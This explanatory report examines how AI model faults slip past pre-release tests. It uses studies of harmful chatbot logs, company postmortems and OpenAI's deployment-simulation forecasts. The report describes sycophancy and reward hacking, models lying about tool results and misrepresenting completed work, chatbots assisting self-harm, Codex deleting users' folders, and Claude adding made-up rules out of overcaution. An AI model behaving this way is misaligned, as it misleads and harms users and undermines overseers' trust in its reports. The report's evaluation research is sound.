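The table compares the adjusted scores of four models from 2026 with the changes in factual errors on user-flagged conversations.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional | Replies or claims with errors, flagged conversations |
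|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 48.1 | Starting point |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 3% fewer replies with an error than GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 60.5 | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 64.7 | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns, although the sizes of the improvements differ. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.7 points on HealthBench Professional but made only slightly fewer factual errors. The order depends on the adjustment for length, because without it GPT-5.5 would have the highest HealthBench score of the four.

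Testing a model in conversations can also reveal faults that exam questions cannot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked for more information much less often than GPT-5.2, which was a weakness when important details might be missing. People in the Oxford trial often left out such details, so this weakness could matter more to patients than a difference of one or two points on a medical exam.

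### Logs from people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues studied very long use by collecting chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They recruited some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, which supports such users. They excluded logs with no sign of delusions, which left 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was about 82 because a few were very long. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

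About half of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The grader found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages, and chatbots presenting themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but that category is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener might also do. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance, which is a clearer warning sign.

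The chatbots responded inconsistently to messages about suicide and violence. After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases.

The researchers also tested whether certain kinds of messages were associated with longer conversations. They compared how many messages followed each kind, adjusting for its relative position in the conversation. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

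Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, or that safeguards may weaken in long conversations. Alternatively, people who want a romantic relationship with a chatbot may both write more romantic messages and stay longer. A chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so. The logs cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could, by giving the same user messages to different versions of a chatbot.

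The sample also cannot show how many users suffer such harm, because it includes only people who had reported it. It has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots flattered those people just as often, flattery alone would not explain why only some users developed delusions. The logs do show that these replies occurred in released products, over months of use that no short test had covered.

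### A broad sample of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they used a tool that rates conversations and summarises groups of similar ones.

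The most common severe form was potential distortion of a user's view of reality, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In one pattern, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In another, it wrote the full text of romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and users appeared to send them with few changes.

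The study measures these rates far better than logs from 19 volunteers could, but it mostly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers generally could not see what users did next. Privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they could not follow one person for months as Moore and colleagues did. They did find some direct evidence of harm, including users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

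Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers do not attribute it to any model. The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal decisions. Sending the same prompts to the old and new models would have shown whether the models contributed.

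Users gave the affected conversations more positive ratings than average. A developer who relied on ratings could therefore mistake the fault for an improvement.

### When the requests change

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how changes in users' requests affect a model trained on earlier requests. Their framework, LENS, uses the opening messages of WildChat conversations. For the comparison over time, they divided the messages into 12 periods and trained one model on messages from early periods and the original replies. They trained a second model, the "oracle", on messages up to and including the period used for testing.

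GPT-4o then chose the better of the two models' replies to each of 100 new prompts, or declared a tie. Seegmiller and Preum made similar comparisons between groups of users and between locations, for a total of 192 pairings of training and test data. They ran each pairing with three small open models.

MAUVE, one of several scores used to measure how much the prompts had changed, groups prompts with similar content and compares how often each group appears in two collections. A score near 1 means the collections are alike, and random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

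| What differed | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons that the first model lost. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a reply can lose by being only slightly worse. The effect of time was modest but tended to grow with the gap between training and testing.

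The amount of change in the prompts does not explain these results well. Prompts differed less between user groups than over time, yet losses were about twice as common between user groups. One possible reason is that both models in the time comparison had learned from the early periods, while those in the other comparisons shared no training data. Another is that some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly, so the oracle may have trained on near copies of the test prompts. Language may also explain part of the difference between locations. The researchers meant to keep only English prompts, but one of their examples from Paris is in French.

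These results apply most directly to a company that trains a small model on its own customers' requests. Large general-purpose models, which LENS did not test, may cope better with new kinds of request. But any company could use the same idea to check whether its benchmark is out of date. The rail company could measure how similar its test questions are to this month's requests, and compare that with how similar two random halves of those requests are to each other. If the first similarity were much lower, the company would have a reason to add new questions, even if the assistant's benchmark score had not changed.

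### What the logs leave out

Logs omit some conversations because users delete them or refuse to let a company analyse them. OpenAI also offers eligible business customers an arrangement under which it retains none of their data, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If hospitals and law firms choose such arrangements more often than other customers, the remaining logs will contain too few medical and legal requests, and a larger sample of those logs would not fix this.

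Complaints miss even more errors. If 1,000 customers receive a wrong refund deadline, perhaps 100 notice and ten report it. A more prominent report button could triple the number of reports without any change in the assistant. Checking a random sample of replies avoids this problem, but only if the grader has the facts needed to judge them. A grader with web access can check public information but not the terms of a private booking.

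Outsiders usually have to accept the developer's figures. Moore and colleagues depended on volunteers and urge companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases. Even published figures can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement gives scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The ratio between the two scores is also about three, so the benchmark may measure false claims about what the model can do rather than errors about the world.

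Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that Astra's score changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later changed back. OpenAI attributed such changes to noise and corrections. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. With 500 items, a change from 4.2% to 2% would be about as large as chance could easily produce. With 5,000, it would almost certainly mean that OpenAI had changed the model, its settings or the test.

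## Developers' accounts of faults that passed their tests

Outsiders can see that an answer or a score has changed, but usually not why. The developer is more likely to find out, because it has the server records and the history of every change to the product. After a serious fault, it may publish a postmortem, a report on what went wrong and why its tests didn't prevent it.

Postmortems are good evidence of how a fault gets past tests, but not of how often this happens. If a company's tests catch 95 of every 100 faults before release, the public will rarely read about those 95. The company also decides what its postmortem includes, so other people's accounts of the same events are valuable.

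### Three server bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the software that runs Claude.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model with a context window of a million tokens, and those requests got worse replies. From August 5, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A server that had answered one message was likely to get the follow-ups, so some users got repeated bad replies while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

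The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers that, from August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The software used an approximate "top-k" step to find the most probable tokens quickly. This step may make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter, but the bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. Suppose the rail assistant is about to name the last day for a refund and gives "Wednesday" a probability of 95%, "Thursday" 3% and "Friday" 2%. If the step drops "Wednesday", the reply will be fluent but name the wrong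 day.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a compiler fault that appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Server load can also change a reply at temperature zero, but the effects of this fault were far worse.

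Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. These didn't reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and finishes the task. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It plans to start running evaluations continuously on production servers, which suggests that its earlier evaluations could not have detected the misrouting.

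At first, the fault would have been hard to detect even by testing live traffic. If normal replies were 90% accurate and misrouted ones 80%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. To detect this reliably, a developer would need about 2.2 million questions before the change and as many after it. If 16% were misrouted, accuracy would fall by 1.6 points and the developer would need about 5,900 each time. Testing each type of server separately would take only about 200 questions on each, because their accuracy would differ by the full 10 points.

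Users' reports led Anthropic to the bugs, but slowly. Reports from early August looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the symptoms looked random when taken together. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples that reproduced the bugs.

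Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and switched to an exact top-k step, which is slightly less efficient. It also added a check for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It was never able to reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. The evidence that this bug affected Haiku 3.5 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affected Sonnet 4.

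### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. None of them affected the API, so an outsider who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

| Change | Dates | Effect | What tests showed before release |
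|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a long pause | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | No fault |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | No fault |

Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change, which lowered the default effort from high to medium, would give slightly worse results. The company made the change because high effort sometimes made the model think for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company underestimated how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite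 right in saying that internal tests and staff use caught none of the three problems.

Anthropic intended the second change to make old sessions faster to resume. Claude's reasoning from earlier turns normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Servers keep recently processed text in a temporary store, called a cache, so they don't have to process the whole conversation again at every turn. The cached text is gone after an hour without a message. Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point, so that the servers would have less text to reprocess.

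A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn and left only the most recent block of reasoning. If a programmer came back from lunch and resumed a session, Claude might still have a record of rewriting a function but not its reasons for doing so, and so undo the work. Each deletion also caused another cache miss, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The bug caused both kinds of drift, since the product changed on March 26 and each affected session then got worse after a pause.

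The change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Few tests are likely to include such a session, although a tester could simulate the wait by moving the program's clock forward. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions.

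Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They later gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated reviewer, which found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. One known bug is too little evidence to judge how often such a reviewer would miss faults or raise false alarms.

The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. No decline appeared in several weeks of tests. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, and used a broader set of evaluations. Scores on one of these dropped 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, a difference that a test with fewer than a thousand questions can easily miss. The matching result in two models makes chance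 a less likely explanation, although some scores will fall by chance when a company runs many evaluations.

Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the product initially reproduced the problems, so it credits users' feedback and reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, with less research and shallower reasoning. Her findings fit the causes Anthropic identified, though the postmortem doesn't confirm every finding. Some users had already cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reports that several felt "gaslit" by the company's first response.

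Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers use, and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes. It will also gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. InfoQ mentions two complaints from Reddit users that the postmortem does not address. Some say Claude Code passes tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expect, and one reported that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

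### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on real users before the full release, and the results suggested it was an improvement, although it had made the model sycophantic. In one stage of training, a model writes replies, software scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

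ChatGPT began to praise its users excessively, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

Before release, OpenAI ran fixed evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of users who had the old one. Users liked the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return to it daily.

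The A/B test was a poor check because OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval and then counted that approval as evidence that the model was better. Ratings also come too early to capture some of the harm. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs-up and discover the plan's problems only after spending money on it. User ratings in the Claude logs that Sharma and colleagues studied were misleading in the same way.

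Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the new model was slightly off, but accounts differ on how clear their warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Staff noticed only a vague symptom if OpenAI's version is complete, but if the employees are right, human testers identified the fault and the company overruled them because of the A/B test.

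OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. A/B tests usually compare a new version with the current one, so a model can drift a long way through a series of small changes that users like.

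OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned a trial phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, since the flattering version also did better on daily return rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a fixed test for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was possible.

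### The spread of goblins

A much less harmful habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins, developed over several releases of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. OpenAI trained this personality with a reward signal meant to encourage playful language, but the signal also tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned these creatures.

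After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to look for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time. No evaluation score had fallen sharply, and a benchmark that checks only whether an answer is right would not penalize a correct answer for an irrelevant mention of a goblin.

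The cause became easier to find with GPT-5.4, when mentions rose again. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so such mentions were about 78 times as frequent per reply with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI then compared replies the model had written to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy signal gave higher scores to the replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

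The habit had also spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion as in replies with them. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop contributed, in which the reward made the model mention creatures more often, some of its replies became examples for further training, and those examples strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many such examples, which supports this explanation, though training the same model without them would be a stronger test.

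OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

A test could have found the change even if nobody had thought to check for goblins. A developer can send the same prompts to an old and a new version and compare how often each word appears in the replies. With tens of thousands of words, some frequencies will differ by chance, so the developer would need a strict threshold and a person to decide which differences matter. When OpenAI later searched for similar habits, it identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

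### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The chatbot may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, for example, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages. This is alignment drift within a session, and it can happen without any update to the product. In 2023, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session because very long sessions could confuse the model.

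OpenAI's statement is credible because the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem, but OpenAI didn't say how often its safeguards fail or after how many messages they weaken. According to The Decoder, the company later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Because that figure covers difficult cases, it can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail in ordinary use.

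A safeguard can also fail in a long conversation if it checks each message separately. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was safer but couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates for cases where signs of risk emerge gradually.

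Tests can also miss faults in agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks, which staff used under monitoring before any wider release. They saw unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had not covered, and the company paused access. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped to prevent unwanted behaviour.

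OpenAI also turned the failures into new evaluations, and reports that improvements on these led to safer behaviour in use. This is useful evidence that tests based on real incidents can predict what happens after release, although the company gives no figures for this. The monitored trial did much less harm than a public failure would have, but it was still a deployment, and the first set of tests had missed the behaviour.

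### When signals from users fail

Complaints are a weak signal while a fault is still rare. Suppose users complain about one in 1,000 good replies and one in 100 bad ones. A bug that spoils 0.8% of replies would raise complaints by only about 7%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. If the bug spread to 16% of replies, complaints would more than double. Anthropic's experience in August 2025 roughly followed this pattern.

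Reading a random sample of conversations conflicts with users' privacy. Summarising tools like the one Sharma and colleagues used partly solve this, but they are better at finding broad patterns than bugs that an engineer can reproduce only with the exact prompt. Companies also have to know what to search for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came from puzzling emails that users sent to Altman and other leaders.

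One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude Code can see a bad result and correct it, but an automated process may carry the error through several more tasks before anyone notices.

Complaints can also suggest a larger decline than investigators can find. After OpenAI released a new model for Codex in September 2025, more and more users said the assistant had become worse, although the company's main product figures showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the search for a cause. The team moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers and improved the feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it. It then examined more than 100 reports a day.

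The team found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell as the number of compactions in a session increased, and more sessions were using compaction. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' earlier finding that compaction barely affected a model's manner, because a summary can preserve the tone of a conversation while omitting a file name.

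Targeted evaluations confirmed the effects of the hardware and compaction, so tests could detect these faults once the team knew what to look for. The evaluations also ruled out other suspected causes, including web search and two months of changes to the prompts. Customers had also begun to connect Codex to more outside tools, while the team's evaluations favoured simpler setups. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the product.

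User reports are most useful when they describe a specific combination of circumstances. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most happened when users had turned off Codex's usual protections and given it full access to their computers, and the model tried to redefine the home folder as a temporary one but deleted the real folder by mistake. A general coding benchmark could run for a long time and never produce that combination, but a tester who has read the reports can recreate it.

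Complaints without such detail can be hard to interpret, as a dispute in November 2026 shows. Users accused Claude of sabotaging their work across a range of uses, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). The head of a dating company said Claude had secretly added a rule to ignore users' preferences about skin tone.

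RBC-Ukraine's news report *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* includes a reply from Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team, who denied any intent to sabotage. He attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too firmly to rules it made up during a long task. He said the company had seen this in several models and in its own work. Arbus also said that Anthropic had deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research, so a user could mistake an intended restriction for a fault.

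Some users asked Claude why it had behaved as it did and took its apology as a confession. Drew Breunig, a software company founder, objected that a model will almost always apologise after a failed session, even if its decision was right. A much better way to test whether Claude's own rules had caused the failure would be to run the same task several times from the same files, with and without the long history.

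## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked against real traffic

Companies write postmortems after a fault has reached users. A developer could instead estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave, then compare the estimate with what happens. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for three releases of GPT-5 models with a method called deployment simulation, which uses the new model to replay real conversations.

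### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose the rail company wants to give its assistant a new model. A deployment simulation would have five steps:

1. The company picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, it keeps the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a copy of the product.
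3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before.
4. A model grader labels the replies for each known kind. If it finds a made-up refund rule in 30 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
5. After release, the company runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

A prefix might contain twelve turns about a missed connection and end with "So what do I get back?" The test therefore includes real examples of the long histories and vague messages that a one-turn benchmark leaves out. But the new model writes only one reply, and the earlier replies in the prefix are the old model's, so the replay will not show whether the new model tends to make a mistake early on and then build on it. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates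 in preliminary experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or text that reinforces a user's delusions. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing tool results.

One category, "fabricated facts", is much narrower than hallucination. It covers only statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates that they are false. A wrong refund deadline would not count if the model also treated it as correct in its reasoning, so the study leaves out many hallucinations.

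It doesn't measure inconsistency or within-session drift either, but the same set-up could. A developer could generate several replies to each prefix and see how often they disagree. To measure drift, the developer could replay the same final message with and without the earlier turns. This would avoid comparing long and short conversations from different people, as one would with ordinary logs.

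### How close the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues mostly measure accuracy with a multiplicative error:

error = larger rate ÷ smaller rate

For hateful content, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 39.0. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, which here is about 1.6. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of either twice or half the real rate has an error of 2. The researchers add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

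*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a fault's real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 combinations of category and release.

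A much simpler forecast is that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply that this forecast would also have had a median error of about 1.5. Its correlation with the real rates would have been 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Both correlations are high mainly because some faults are over a hundred times as common as others, and common faults tend to stay common.

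Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this simple forecast. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases they later counted. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the result did not support their prediction.

The researchers point out that the simulation won in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Dividing the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group, where the simple forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor. It favours the simple forecast in the second group, where that forecast's error is bound to be smaller. Large changes matter most to a developer, but a developer can't know before release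 which categories will have them.

The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for its system cards, chosen from real traffic because earlier models had handled them badly. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

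Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were ties on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to these prompts. Without extremism, the scores for large changes are 9 and 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ties are still a weakness, because a test that every model passes cannot show which one is worse.

A developer can also use the difficult prompts to forecast the rate itself, by working out how results on them related to real rates for earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were better than these in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the history of this result makes it less convincing. The first forecasts, made on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, gave p = 0.13. In April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, the team made new forecasts with an improved simulation, which gave p = 0.006.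 After looking at the rates, it corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts seem worse than they were, which led to the final figure. The team says that this final result should not count as confirmation.

These are the GPT-5.4 results for five forms of deception, in cases per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
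| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.09 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted this almost exactly, which would have been a valuable warning before release. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but the rate rose by a fifth.

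Calculator hacking, the disguised use of a browser as a calculator, is both the best evidence for the audit and its worst forecast. The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and concluded that the audit would have found the fault before release. They knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. One fairly common fault is too little evidence to judge whether the audit would find rarer or subtler ones.

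The forecast for GPT-5.4 implied that calculator hacking had almost disappeared, but it had become three times as common. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and prompts matched real use, so any difference in rates between the replay and real use had to come from chance or from the copy of the product. They then compared this replay with the original forecast, which used the same model and copy but took its prompts from conversations with GPT-5.2.

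Most of the largest errors came from the imperfect copy. If the copy had matched the real product, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected this.

The result agrees with the comparisons between APIs and user accounts, in which the parts around a model changed its answers. It is also encouraging, because a developer can improve its copy of the product but can't control what users will ask next month. But even a perfect copy would have missed Anthropic's misrouted requests, because that fault arose on live servers.

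The real rates also changed while a single model was in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from that model to the next. The change between models was larger only in the categories with the most variation. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, and users' requests may have changed too, so the weekly figures mix drift with changes in what people asked for. Replaying a fixed set of prefixes every week would separate the two.

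Chance probably explains part of the weekly variation. The study covered about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if they were evenly spread. A fault with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, and a chance rise from one case to three would look as if the rate had tripled.

Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, which should reduce the error from changing prompts. The variation also limits how much a developer can learn from any single forecast. The team measured GPT-5.4 two weeks after release, and a rate that was accurate then may be out of date two months later.

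### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. An unreleased model can't safely be connected to live systems because it might delete data or leak secrets, which are among the harms the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

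The tool simulator could look at the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of other tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. If the rail assistant looked up the same booking as before, a simulator like this could return the same record. If the assistant issued a refund that the old assistant had refused, the simulator could write a plausible confirmation without moving any money, but it would have less information to work from because the original conversation contains no such refund.

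GPT-5.4 then compared simulated versions of the final turn with real ones and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

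This is good evidence that the copy was realistic, but only for tasks whose code OpenAI could recover in full. An outside customer's agent may depend on private systems that no simulator can access. Checking the copy is also easier than forecasting how a new model will behave.

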